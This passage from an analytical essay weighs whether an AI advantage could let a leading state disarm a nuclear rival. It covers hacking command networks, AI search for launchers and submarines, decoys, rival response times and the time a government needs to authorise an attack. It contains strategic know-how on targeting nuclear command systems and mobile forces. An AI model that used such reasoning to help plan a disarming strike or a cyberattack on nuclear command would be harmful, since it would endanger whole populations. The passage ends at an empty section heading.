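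Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, while an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute puts the number above 250. They include satellites that look for the heat of a launch, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. States deliberately run some of these systems on different radio frequencies and software, so a weakness in one may not exist in another. Parts of them may also use little digital technology. The warheads aren't connected to any network, and Goldstein and Salib conclude that nobody could hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

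The calculation overstates the defender's chances if the channels share a hidden weakness, such as a component from the same supplier, because ten channels might then fail together. An AI that can do original security research would be well suited to finding such a weakness, and people who believed their systems were independent might never have looked for it. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and says vulnerabilities almost certainly exist.

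But some defences don't depend on the network. A British submarine captain who concludes that the country has been destroyed can open the prime minister's letter, and the Modern War Institute reports that Russia has kept the Soviet Dead Hand system. These measures are already in place, so faster AI research can't outrun a rival's efforts to adopt them. Cutting the links might even cause a launch. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

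### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy points out that an attacker can't test its malware on the real target, because the attempt might look like the start of a nuclear strike. The attacker would have to test it on a copy of the rival's network, and that copy could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world.

AISI's experience shows how hard it is to make a good copy. Its builders had invented the network themselves, but they still got a router setting wrong, had to leave out a standard protection, and gave the models an easier target than they had planned. An attacker copying a foreign command network would make more mistakes and might not discover them. The attacker's AI could then succeed in every rehearsal by using a flaw that existed only in the copy.

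The leader could run an authorized AI attack on its own command network. That would show whether its AI can defeat this general kind of system, and it might reveal weaknesses that both countries share. It wouldn't show whether a particular Russian or Chinese system would fail at a particular moment.

A state can also break into a network quietly in peacetime and leave the damage for later. Breaking in early proves that the attacker can get in, but the access doesn't last. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that AI is helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand in one month. If an attacker had access to 20 networks and a 5 percent chance of losing each one in any month, it would have a 36 percent chance of keeping all 20 for a month. Over six months,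 the chance would fall well below 1 percent.

An attacker could use AI to keep breaking back in, cheaply and within hours. But each new break-in gives the rival another chance to notice, and discovering an intruder in its nuclear command system could start the crisis the attacker hoped to avoid. The defenders may be slow to use AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a senior NCSC official's view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

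So far, attackers outside the laboratory have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none exploit new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But what criminals do with cheap models reveals little about what a superpower could do with its best one, and a government with a new method would try to keep it secret.

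All this makes design and testing (D) take longer than one might expect for software. In the first section's example, the leader still needed 25 months in total after cutting B to one month, and D took 12 of them. AISI needed five months to build one small network. AI could build copies much faster, but it couldn't include facts about the rival that nobody has collected. A leader could skip most of the testing, as the United States did with the uranium bomb, but it would then be risking its cities on software it had never tried on the real target.

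### Finding forces in data a state already has

Better analysis of existing intelligence avoids some of these problems because it doesn't involve the rival's systems. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. It also has plenty of pictures of the mobile launchers that China parades through Beijing. An AI trained on those pictures could search the rest of the data for launchers, which Winter-Levy calls a proven use of AI.

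A rival might not know that anything had changed, because the improvement would be inside a computer and the satellites and their orbits would stay the same. Pruet and colleagues make the same point about an advance in a small datacentre, which could uncover a rival's secrets and be essentially impossible to see from outside. The time the rival takes to notice (N) could therefore be very long.

Old data can also become more valuable. States record encrypted messages they can't read, hoping to read them later. A mathematical breakthrough in codebreaking could make years of these messages readable at once, without any new antenna or satellite. Pruet and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI's growing ability to make advances in mathematics and algorithms, even where states adopt newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Old messages could reveal habits, such as where launcher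 crews hide and how often they move, but not where a launcher is today.

Fast analysis matters because launchers move. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts take three hours to spot it in a satellite image, and a missile takes half an hour to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 140 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 62,000 square kilometres. If AI makes the analysis instant, only the half-hour flight remains, and the area falls to about 1,260 square kilometres, 49 times smaller.

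That is still a large area. If one warhead could destroy launchers across 50 square kilometres (an invented figure), the leader would need 25 warheads for each launcher, or 2,500 for a hundred of them. The New START treaty limited the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Missiles fired from closer in, with a flight time of 15 minutes, would reduce the number needed to about 630, which a superpower does have. These areas are overestimates, because launchers keep mostly to roads and spend much of their time parked. Better analysis alone could therefore make a real difference against launchers.

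### What the sensors never recorded

Submarines are harder to find, because analysis can pick out a faint signal in the data but not one that no sensor picked up. Only low-frequency sound travels far through seawater. The US Navy succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Russian and Chinese missile submarines now generally stay closer to home, where their own forces can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors.

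Even when a sensor picks up a trace of a submarine, software can extract only a limited amount of information from it. Averaging independent measurements reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of their number, so detecting a signal ten times fainter takes 100 times as much data, and the submarine may move while the sensor collects that data. Better ocean models and combining different kinds of sensor would help, but at some point the leader would need more sensors in the water, which would take years of construction that other states could see.

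The rival can also put false signals into the data. Russia and Ukraine have both used large numbers of decoys that imitate the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment. In the launcher example with the 15-minute flight, 300 decoys that the AI couldn't tell from the 100 real launchers would raise the number of warheads needed from about 630 back to about 2,500. The Modern War Institute expects AI to improve deception also, for instance by directing underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. It concludes that leads in this contest may be brief and hard to assess while they last.

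A rival that doesn't know about the leader's new software has less reason to buy decoys. But many states already hide their forces as a precaution, which would give them some protection against software they don't know about.

The leader can test its analysis more easily than its malware. It can predict where a launcher will be tomorrow and check the prediction on the next satellite pass. These checks measure how accurately it tracks the launchers it has found, but reveal little about the ones it hasn't. Suppose the leader finds 90 launchers in satellite images and 80 by intercepting signals, with 72 on both lists. It intercepted signals from 80 percent of the launchers in the images, so if the two methods are independent, it should have intercepted signals from about 80 percent of all launchers. That puts the total at about 100, of which the leader has found 98. If the rival keeps another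 20 in tunnels and never lets them transmit, the leader won't detect them by either method, and its estimate will still be 100 when the true total is 120.

### Would buying time be enough?

After finding a rival's launchers or shutting down its command network, the leader would still have to use its existing weapons to destroy the rival's forces. Winter-Levy suggests that hacking might therefore help mainly by delaying the rival's response while the leader tracks and strikes those forces. The time needed varies enormously between parts of an arsenal.

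| Rival's forces | How long the delay must last | What the leader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | About half an hour | Score almost a direct hit on each |
| Mobile launchers in garrison | About half an hour | Strike known bases |
| Mobile launchers that have dispersed | Minutes to hours | Find each one and strike before it moves |
| Submarines at sea | Until the last one is found, possibly weeks | Find and sink all of them |
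| Forces with orders to fire if the government is destroyed | No delay is long enough | Destroy them before they act on those orders |

Delaying a rival's missile launch by half an hour would greatly help an attacker. If hacking kept the warning from reaching the rival's leaders, or their order from reaching the silo crews, the attacker's existing missiles could arrive before the silos fired. Pimpale describes a successful surprise strike as one that could start and end a war between great powers in a matter of hours. A proponent of damage limitation might consider such a delay a major military advantage even if a few of the rival's weapons survived.

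But the delay might give the attack away. If a warning system suddenly stops working, officers have good reason to suspect a missile attack, so the attacker would probably have to make everything look normal. That is harder than switching the system off, and the attacker can't rehearse it on the real system.

A half-hour blackout would be almost useless against submarines unless the leader already knew where they were. Submarines can stay submerged for months, and a blackout lasting weeks would give the rival time to restore its links or send orders another way. A long silence could also persuade a British captain to open the prime minister's letter of last resort.

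A software-only capability is therefore most dangerous to a small nuclear power that keeps its launchers at known bases and has no missile submarines at sea. The leading country could attack such a state with existing missiles and might need to keep it confused for less than an hour. Britain is close to the opposite case because all its nuclear weapons are carried by submarines. Russia and China have silos and launchers that a short delay in responding would expose, but an attacker would also need to find every submarine the target had on patrol, using only the sensors it already had.

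## How quickly could a rival notice and respond?

Some protections, such as the British prime minister's sealed letter, already exist, but a new defence takes time. After the leader starts work, the rival has to notice (N), choose a response (C) and field it (F). These steps took 18, 6 and 18 months in the first section's invented example, but real times have varied widely. The Soviet Union once chose a response within two weeks, and another time took about twenty years to field one.

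### Deciding and procuring

Governments usually take much longer to procure nuclear weapons than to make decisions about them. Those decisions often seem to take years because people count the procurement time too.

The Soviet atomic bomb is the clearest case of a response that took far longer to build than to decide on. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a special committee to build a bomb. Its decree put the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, in charge and gave the new committee ten days to recommend which laboratories and factories to take over. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949, so an instant decision would have saved only two weeks.

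Four years was fast, partly because the Soviet Union had spies in the American project. The first Soviet model was an analogue of the American plutonium bomb, according to the summary of the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), so the designers knew the design would work. Without the stolen information, the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises the historian David Holloway's research in Soviet archives.

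The Soviet leaders took much longer to believe in the threat than to choose a response. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb, and others later reported on the American project in detail. But Beria suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste enormous resources. Even a report that the Americans were about to test a bomb didn't make the leaders act urgently. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the Soviet project's scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like."

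The Soviet delay in responding to intelligence about the bomb had some justification. In 1942 the German army was advancing into the Soviet Union, and spending money on nuclear research was hard to justify, according to The New York Review of Books. Stalin had discounted warnings of the German invasion in 1941, which nearly led to disaster, but a summary of Holloway in *Stalin and Intelligence* concludes that he was right to be wary of the intelligence about the bomb. A government can notice a distant threat and still have good reasons to deal with a closer one first.

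By the test in the first section, the United States outran the Soviet Union by about four years. Counting from the summer of 1942, it took three years to build an atomic bomb, while the Soviet Union took seven. But this lead did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. It had only nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, which were far too few to seriously threaten such a large country, according to Carnegie Quarterly.

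The two-week decision may also be hard to repeat. Stalin was a dictator, and Hiroshima had given him undeniable proof that the bomb worked. A leading country planning a surprise would avoid giving its rival such proof.

### What a buildup looks like from above

Large construction projects used to be much easier to hide. In the early Cold War, American intelligence questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, partly to learn where its bases were. From the summer of 1960, satellites could photograph the whole country (Long and Green 2015, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*).

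Outsiders can now find a military buildup within months, as they did with China's missile silos. In late 2020 China began a new phase of silo construction at a training area, and by the end of February 2021 it had 11 silos under way there, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Major excavation began in early 2021 on a much larger field in the western desert. The Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) reported that field's discovery on 30 June, about half a year after the digging started. Analysts found two more fields that summer.

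These analysts worked outside government with commercial images, so a government with its own satellites could have known sooner. The next field may be easier to find, because Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* uses the terrain around known fields to identify other places where China could build quickly.

A leader that built tens of thousands of space interceptors would be at least as conspicuous. Pimpale admits that such interceptors are hard to disguise and that the buildup would be extremely visible. The United States has already announced parts of a similar programme, so China can learn of them without spies. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028 and is pursuing a missile shield called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors in space.

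Satellite pictures leave a lot out, however. *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (Federation of American Scientists) reports that China put shelters over its silo sites and months later had neither confirmed nor denied what they were for. When journalists asked about one field, the foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the situation, according to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Arms Control Association). In 2021 the analyst Jeffrey Lewis thought the silos were probably for the DF-41 missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) links them to an older family, the DF-31, but is still unsure which version.

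The number of warheads is harder still to judge. CounterVortex's *China*, which condensed the federation's findings, reported about 250 new silos but left open whether China would fill them all or keep some empty as decoys. At the time, China's long-range land-based missiles carried about 185 warheads. If China filled every new silo, they could carry 415 warheads with one per missile, or more than 875 with three.

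Experts have all seen China's missile silos, but they also disagree about why it is expanding its nuclear force. According to Asia Times, the researcher Emily Gill argues that Chinese leaders fear American sensors, accurate weapons and missile defences could destroy their small force before it could retaliate. Many people in Washington think China is racing towards parity with the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds in Chinese sources that the size of the force has changed with the leadership's view of who its main adversary is.

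A leader could take advantage of such doubts. Pimpale suggests that it might disguise weapons in orbit as something unrelated, such as a space data centre. Companies already launch thousands of satellites a year, so a rival that counted every launch might still not know what the satellites were for.

### Seeing and believing

Beria underestimated a real weapon, but governments can also overestimate a weapon that doesn't work. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects both mistakes with military AI. People think a technology works better than it does during a "hype period", and worse than it does during a "trust gap". A rival in a hype period would waste money on defences against something harmless but would be safe, while one in a trust gap could lose years before responding.

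Even experts can misjudge a military capability for a long time. During the Cold War, many of the best civilian analysts thought nobody could reliably follow missile submarines. The physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet of them for long. Long and Green show that the US Navy was tracking Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the late 1960s and early 1970s, sometimes for an entire patrol. The evidence was classified, so a sensible person who had read every public source would have reached the wrong conclusion.

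Intelligence services receive many warnings, and most are false. A government that believed all of them would constantly change its nuclear forces. AI might help analysts combine evidence from many sources, but it couldn't remove the suspicion that an adversary had planted some of it.

### Which responses are fastest?

A rival that believes a warning could respond in many ways. The table sorts these responses by roughly how long each would take after an order to go ahead.

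| Response | Time needed | What it protects against | Accident risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Minutes, if the warning system already exists | Destruction of silos by missiles with a long flight | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Higher alert and dispersal | Hours to weeks | A surprise strike on garrisons, ports and airfields | More accidents, and the leader may think an attack is coming |
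| Passing launch authority to local commanders | Days to weeks | The loss of leaders or communications | A commander could launch by mistake or without permission |
| Decoys, netting and changed patrols | Weeks to months | Better satellites and faster analysis | Crews that stay silent may miss orders or corrections |
| More silos, launchers and warheads | About three years or more | Larger strikes and missile defence | More weapons to guard, and a faster arms race |
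| New submarines | Five years or more | Better submarine tracking | The same arms race, with more nuclear patrols at sea |

A rival can respond fastest by using equipment it already owns. Suppose it has one missile submarine at sea, and the leader has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking it. If the rival sends out three more and the leader has the same independent chance against each, the leader's chance of sinking all four is 66 percent. But the rival couldn't keep all four at sea indefinitely, because submarines need maintenance and crews need rest.

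Launch on warning has two large weaknesses, although it seems the easiest change because a government could adopt it without moving any missiles. First, Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, but a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten. Second, a state needs satellites or radars that can detect the attack, and China is believed to be still developing its satellite system.

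The longer a state keeps a policy of launch on warning, the more likely it is to act on a false alarm at some point. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. If a state had a 1 percent chance each year of a false alarm that its leaders believed, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18 percent. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

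Hiding takes longer than raising the alert level, but it is safer. In the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers without a confirmed kill. The Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. Long and Green warn against relying on this example. The United States had not studied the launchers' habits beforehand, and an attacker with nuclear warheads wouldn't need to aim as accurately. A government would also be reluctant to communicate with its nuclear crews only by courier.

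However, a rival could make years of observation much less useful within weeks by changing its launchers' routes and hiding places. Long and Green stress that an attacker must watch mobile missiles continuously to learn where they go, and can't build up this knowledge quickly.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even simple measures reduce safety. Launchers that drive faster are harder to hit but more likely to crash. Crews that use the radio less are harder to find, but also harder to reach if a government wants to cancel an order. Netting and decoys are probably the safest measures, because they don't change who can launch a missile or how quickly.

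Building more weapons is the slowest response. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) reports that China was still developing its three silo fields in January 2024, about three years after digging began. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put China's stockpile at about 350 warheads in 2021 and 620 in 2026, an average increase of 54 a year; the 2026 figure is reported in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600. To go from 620 to the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030, China would have to add roughly 76 to 95 a year.

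### A response that took two decades

The Soviet Union's answer to American submarine tracking shows how slowly a state can respond when it needs new hardware. American underwater microphones could pick up Soviet submarines from hundreds of miles away, and quiet American submarines then followed them. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times.

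One remedy was a missile with a longer range. Delta-class submarines, which the Soviet Union introduced in the 1970s, could threaten the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect them. The other was to make submarines quieter, which took longer. The first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines didn't arrive until the mid-1980s, according to *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), and the US Navy kept most of its advantage until then.

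Soviet leaders probably learned of the danger from their spy ring inside the US Navy well before they fixed it. Long and Green cite Cote's view that Soviet behaviour suggests Soviet leaders took the threat seriously. Much of the twenty-year delay may therefore have been spent on procurement, as with the bomb, although no public record shows how much of it went to noticing, deciding and building.

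Long and Green take no position on whether the United States could ever have carried out a successful disarming strike, and much of the evidence is still secret. Ross (2015) praises their research in *Article Review 41* but notes that they often describe American capabilities with words such as "likely" and "could have".

The Soviet Union also improved its other forces much faster than its submarines. In 1960 the American analyst Andrew Marshall reported that Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours just to load their weapons. During the 1960s the Soviets hardened their silos, deployed many more missiles and cut their alert times from hours to minutes. After these changes, an American president who knew where every Soviet submarine was would still have faced hundreds of missiles on land.

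### Putting months on the three steps

The leader's large buildup in space would take four to eight years to design, test, build and deploy, as estimated in the section on production. Suppose research takes another six months, and the rival notices six months after construction begins. Suppose the rival then takes three months to choose a response, which is slower than Stalin was but fast for a democracy. Decoys and dispersal would take six more months, and new silos would take three to five years. All times in the table are counted from the day the leader starts.

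| Months from the leader's start | Fast leader | Slow leader |
|---|---|---|
| Rival notices | 24 | 36 |
| Decoys and dispersal in place | 33 | 45 |
| New silos in place | 63 to 87 | 75 to 99 |
| Leader's capability ready, before authorisation | 54 | 102 |

With decoys and dispersal, the rival is ready 21 months before the fast leader and 57 months before the slow one. New silos would come at least nine months too late against the fast leader. Even if decoys and dispersal are only temporary measures, they protect the rival while it builds something more durable.

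The rival could lose this margin by doubting what it saw. Soviet leaders waited almost four years after the first firm report of a bomb project to respond at full scale. If the rival in the table doubted the evidence for that long, the fast leader would be ready about two years before even the decoys were in place. But N could also be much shorter than the table assumes, because a government that announces its missile shield years in advance gives its rival a head start. The table doesn't apply to a secret advance in software, which leaves nothing to photograph.

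### Can a few survivors beat a faster opponent?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the defender has the easier job, because only a few of its weapons need to survive. Pimpale replies that every countermeasure has a counter-countermeasure, and that the side with better AI can produce the next one faster and more cheaply. The cost-exchange ratio from the first section is a good way to test these claims.

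Suppose a rival adds 100 missile launchers, each costing $50 million with its missiles, and the leader needs two missiles to destroy each launcher. All prices in this example are invented.

| Situation | Leader spends | Rival spends | Leader's cost per rival dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's missiles cost $50 million each | $10 billion | $5 billion | $2.00 |
| AI cuts the leader's price to $5 million | $1 billion | $5 billion | $0.20 |
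| Rival adds 900 decoys at $1 million each | $10 billion | $5.9 billion | $1.69 |
| Leader learns to recognise 90 percent of the decoys | $1.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $0.32 |
| Rival gets the same AI and cuts its own prices tenfold | $1.9 billion | $0.59 billion | $3.22 |

Pimpale is right that cheap production can reverse the ratio, as it does in the second row. But the rival can cancel a tenfold cost advantage by spending less than a billion dollars on decoys. The leader regains the advantage only if it can tell decoys from real launchers, which depends more on information than on factories, and keeps it only until the rival catches up in AI.

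The calculation also assumes that the leader never mistakes a real launcher for a decoy. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of making that mistake with each of the 100 real launchers, there would be a 63 percent chance that it left at least one alone. That launcher could destroy a city even if the leader had the cost advantage. Buying more missiles wouldn't help unless the leader aimed them at everything that might be real, which would mean using missiles on decoys, as the rival intended.

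Missile defence is supposed to stop the rival's surviving missiles, but it would cost the leader more to stop each missile than it would cost the rival to add one. On Pimpale's figures, 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion and could stop ten missiles fired from the same place at once. That is $2 billion for each extra missile in the salvo. If a missile cost the rival $50 million, the leader would pay 40 times as much to stop it. The same interceptors could also defend against missiles from other parts of the world, so the leader wouldn't have to buy more for every new launch site. Even so, the rival could overwhelm the defence cheaply by firing its surviving missiles together from one place.

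Pimpale's example compares the price of one $100,000 interceptor with that of one $1 million missile. It doesn't account for interceptors in orbit spending most of their time over the wrong part of the world. The comparison is fairer for ground-based interceptors, which don't have this problem, but they would still have to distinguish warheads from decoys in space.

The evidence on submarines also favours the defender. Stefanick (2025) argues that a state can protect its own submarines with the same technologies it uses to find an enemy's, and that protection will very likely improve faster than the threat. Pimpale has a better case against unusual weapons such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo. Poseidon can strike only targets on the coast, where the leader could place sonar and ordinary torpedoes to stop it.

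Faster iteration is harder to test than cost. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed a road-mobile missile, the SS-25, and the US government ordered an urgent programme that same year to target mobile missiles. Long and Green report that the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them, far short of what a disarming strike needs. The United States also worked on a stealthy drone to follow the launchers, but the Cold War ended before it could field one. American leaders noticed the missile and decided how to respond within months, but procurement then took years, as it did for their rivals.

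AI might have greatly shortened that drone's development, and Pimpale's argument requires only that the leader be faster than the rival. But Pimpale accepts that while the gap in AI is small, the defender's measures can substantially delay a strike or make it less likely.

Suppose the rival finds a new way to hide its launchers every 18 months, and the leader takes six months to learn to find them again. The launchers would then be exposed for 12 months out of every 18. If the rival's submarines went through the same cycle on an unrelated schedule, both forces would be exposed at once for an average of eight months in every 18. A faster leader would therefore get real opportunities, but it would have to know when both forces were exposed and approve an attack before the rival changed its methods again.

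## Would the leader's own government be just as slow?

Sceptics point out that if governments are too slow for AI, the leader's government would be too slow as well. A leader that has to approve an attack before its rival changes methods again must decide quickly. The estimates of four to eight years for a large buildup left out authorisation (A), the leader's final step.

Suppose both governments lose exactly the same time in deciding. Then A equals C, the time the rival takes to choose a response, and the two cancel. The leader outruns the rival if

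R + D + B < N + F

The first section's invented example already had this form, because A and C were both 6 months. If both rose to 24 months, the leader would need 72 months and the rival 60, so the rival would still be ready 12 months before the leader. Equal slowness therefore stops the leader from winning by deciding faster, but the leader could still win by building faster than the rival can notice and counter, which is what most versions of the argument depend on.

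But equally inefficient governments can still face different delays. Suppose budget rounds, contract disputes and reviews add a quarter to the time either state takes to design, build or field anything. The leader's 42 months of design and building grow by 10.5 months, and the rival's 18 months of fielding grow by 4.5. The leader loses six months relative to the rival because it has more to build.

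### The capability starts in a company

The US government knew about the bomb from the beginning because the Manhattan Project was a government programme, but most advanced AI comes from private companies. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025. Private investment in American AI had passed $100 billion in 2024, and the biggest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI computing. Aschenbrenner expected the government to absorb the leading laboratories, but it had not done so by May 2026.

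The leader's government therefore also needs time to find out what its own country's laboratories can do. The Modern War Institute essay warns that important military technology could develop without the US government's control, or even its knowledge, and that a company might refuse to share it in a crisis. The leader's sum has no equivalent of the rival's term for noticing (N), so this time has to be counted in A.

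A government could also be slow to gain use of its country's computing power. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this delay as Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use that computing power for national purposes and the moment it is available. A country with far more chips than its rival could still do worse in an emergency if its chips were busy with commercial work and the rival's were already connected to its armed forces.

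Then the military has to learn to use what it gets. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." The retired general Jack Shanahan described decision-makers who hear from one side that AI will end the human race and from the other that it can't add four-digit numbers.

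These are the opinions of experienced people, and nobody has measured the delay they describe. They are mostly about whole armed forces, which have to change how hundreds of thousands of people work. A programme to find launchers or break into a command network might need only a few thousand specialists. Danzig's point counts heavily against Aschenbrenner's longer version, which involves drones and robot factories, but much less against the "mere months" version, in which a small unit does the hacking.

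### How sure would a president have to be?

In a thought experiment Nikita Lalwani suggested to 80,000 Hours, somebody tells the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to believe, with no way to test it first, that the system had identified every decoy and found every hiding place. Sam Winter-Levy added that acting on this belief would mean launching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of nuclear weapons.

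Better AI helps with this less than one might think, because the president may doubt the system itself, and the system's own output can't settle that doubt. Suppose the designers are 99.9 percent sure that the system has found everything, but the president thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw nobody has spotted, such as a kind of decoy the system can't recognise. The chance of success is then about 95 percent (0.95 times 0.999), which leaves roughly a one in twenty chance of nuclear retaliation. Raising the designers' confidence to 100 percent would make almost no difference.

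Checking reduces that kind of doubt, but it takes time. If each independent review has an even chance of catching a fatal flaw, three reviews that find nothing cut the 5 percent to about 0.7 percent, and six cut it to about 0.1 percent. At two months per review, three take six months and six take a year. AI could make each review quicker, but copies of the same AI would probably miss the same flaws, so their reviews wouldn't be independent.

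A bold president might not wait. Ignoring a strike's other downsides, a 5 percent risk of retaliation is worth taking for anyone who thinks leaving the rival armed is more than a twentieth as bad as the retaliation. Someone who believed Aschenbrenner's account of the stakes could easily think that. Winter-Levy doubts that leaders would see it this way, because they know what nuclear war looks like but have only a vague idea of life in a world where another state had won the AI race.

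### Four years with the only bomb

The United States has been in something like this position before. From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had no nuclear retaliation to fear, but it never attacked the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back because they didn't think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they didn't want another war or to be seen by the world as the aggressor.

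Slow bureaucracy does little to explain why the approval never came, because the same government had bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test. In that case A was only about three weeks, since the government was already at war with Japan and nobody had to persuade the public that Japan was an enemy. Whether a government is already at war probably matters more for estimating A than how many committees it has.

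During its nuclear monopoly, however, the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. Truman therefore never had to decide whether to use a decisive capability, and his restraint is weak evidence of what a president who had one would do. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

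American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that expected its lead to end within months might be more tempted to use it.

Some of them didn't realize when their advantage had ended. The Modern War Institute essay describes how American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples from the Soviet test on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials doubted that the monopoly was over, and it took more intelligence to convince them. A rival catching up in AI is unlikely to leave evidence as clear as a radioactive sample. A leader that is slow to notice might gamble on an advantage it no longer has, which would be worse for everybody than being slow to act.

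### Where the leader has the easier job

The leader does have some advantages. It knows what it is building, so its officials can write and debate the plans while the factories are still building. The rival can't start choosing a response until it has noticed something. If the leader in the first section's example did all its authorising during construction, its total would fall from 54 months to 48, while the rival's total would still include C.

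The leader also chooses when to act, whereas the rival has to be ready every day. But this helps only while the capability lasts. In the earlier example of a rival that changes its hiding methods every 18 months, its launchers were exposed for 12 of those months. If approval can't start until the leader has found them, six months of deliberation uses up half of that time, and a year uses up all of it. Secret access to a network may not last that long.

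A small group could shorten the process further. An American president can legally order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so the final decision could take minutes. A president who kept the planning to a few trusted people would also avoid leaks and arguments between departments. But that secrecy would mean doing without most of the independent reviews, which would leave the group less certain of success, however much computing power it had. In the example above, skipping all three reviews saves six months but leaves the risk of retaliation at about 5 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

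The leader could also give much of the staff work to AI, which could draft war plans, legal opinions and training manuals in days. This probably has limits. According to the Modern War Institute, the United States and China have both committed more than once to keeping tight human control over nuclear decisions. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The rival could use AI advisers too, which would make the two governments' delays roughly equal again, unless one set of ministers trusted its advisers more than the other did.

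### The Pentagon tries to hurry

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to use AI much faster. The Department of War (2026) set out the orders in a six-page strategy memorandum:

- The newest AI models should reach military users within 30 days of their public release.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
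- Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's AI office have to justify the refusal within seven days.
- Seven flagship projects had six months to show something to their first users, and one of them is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI does what its operators intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him on the rules that slow data sharing, testing and contracting: "we are blowing up these barriers."

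Thirty days is very fast for a department whose major weapons take more than 12 years on average. But it applies to software that a company has already finished, so it doesn't help a programme that is waiting for rockets or silos. The board also can't waive laws, so Congress still controls the budget.

An order to move quickly also doesn't show that the Pentagon has done so. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) repeats the observation that this was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in as little as four years. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, conceded that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". Danzig made much the same complaint.

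Some of the time saved might be lost later. Hegseth counts testing and certification among the "blockers". Skipping tests shortens design and testing (D), but a president deciding whether to risk American cities would want to see the results of those tests. If the board had waived them, the president's doubt might start at 20 percent instead of 5. It would then take five clean reviews instead of three to get the doubt below 1 percent. At two months each, the two extra reviews would add four months to A.

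### A supplier that said no

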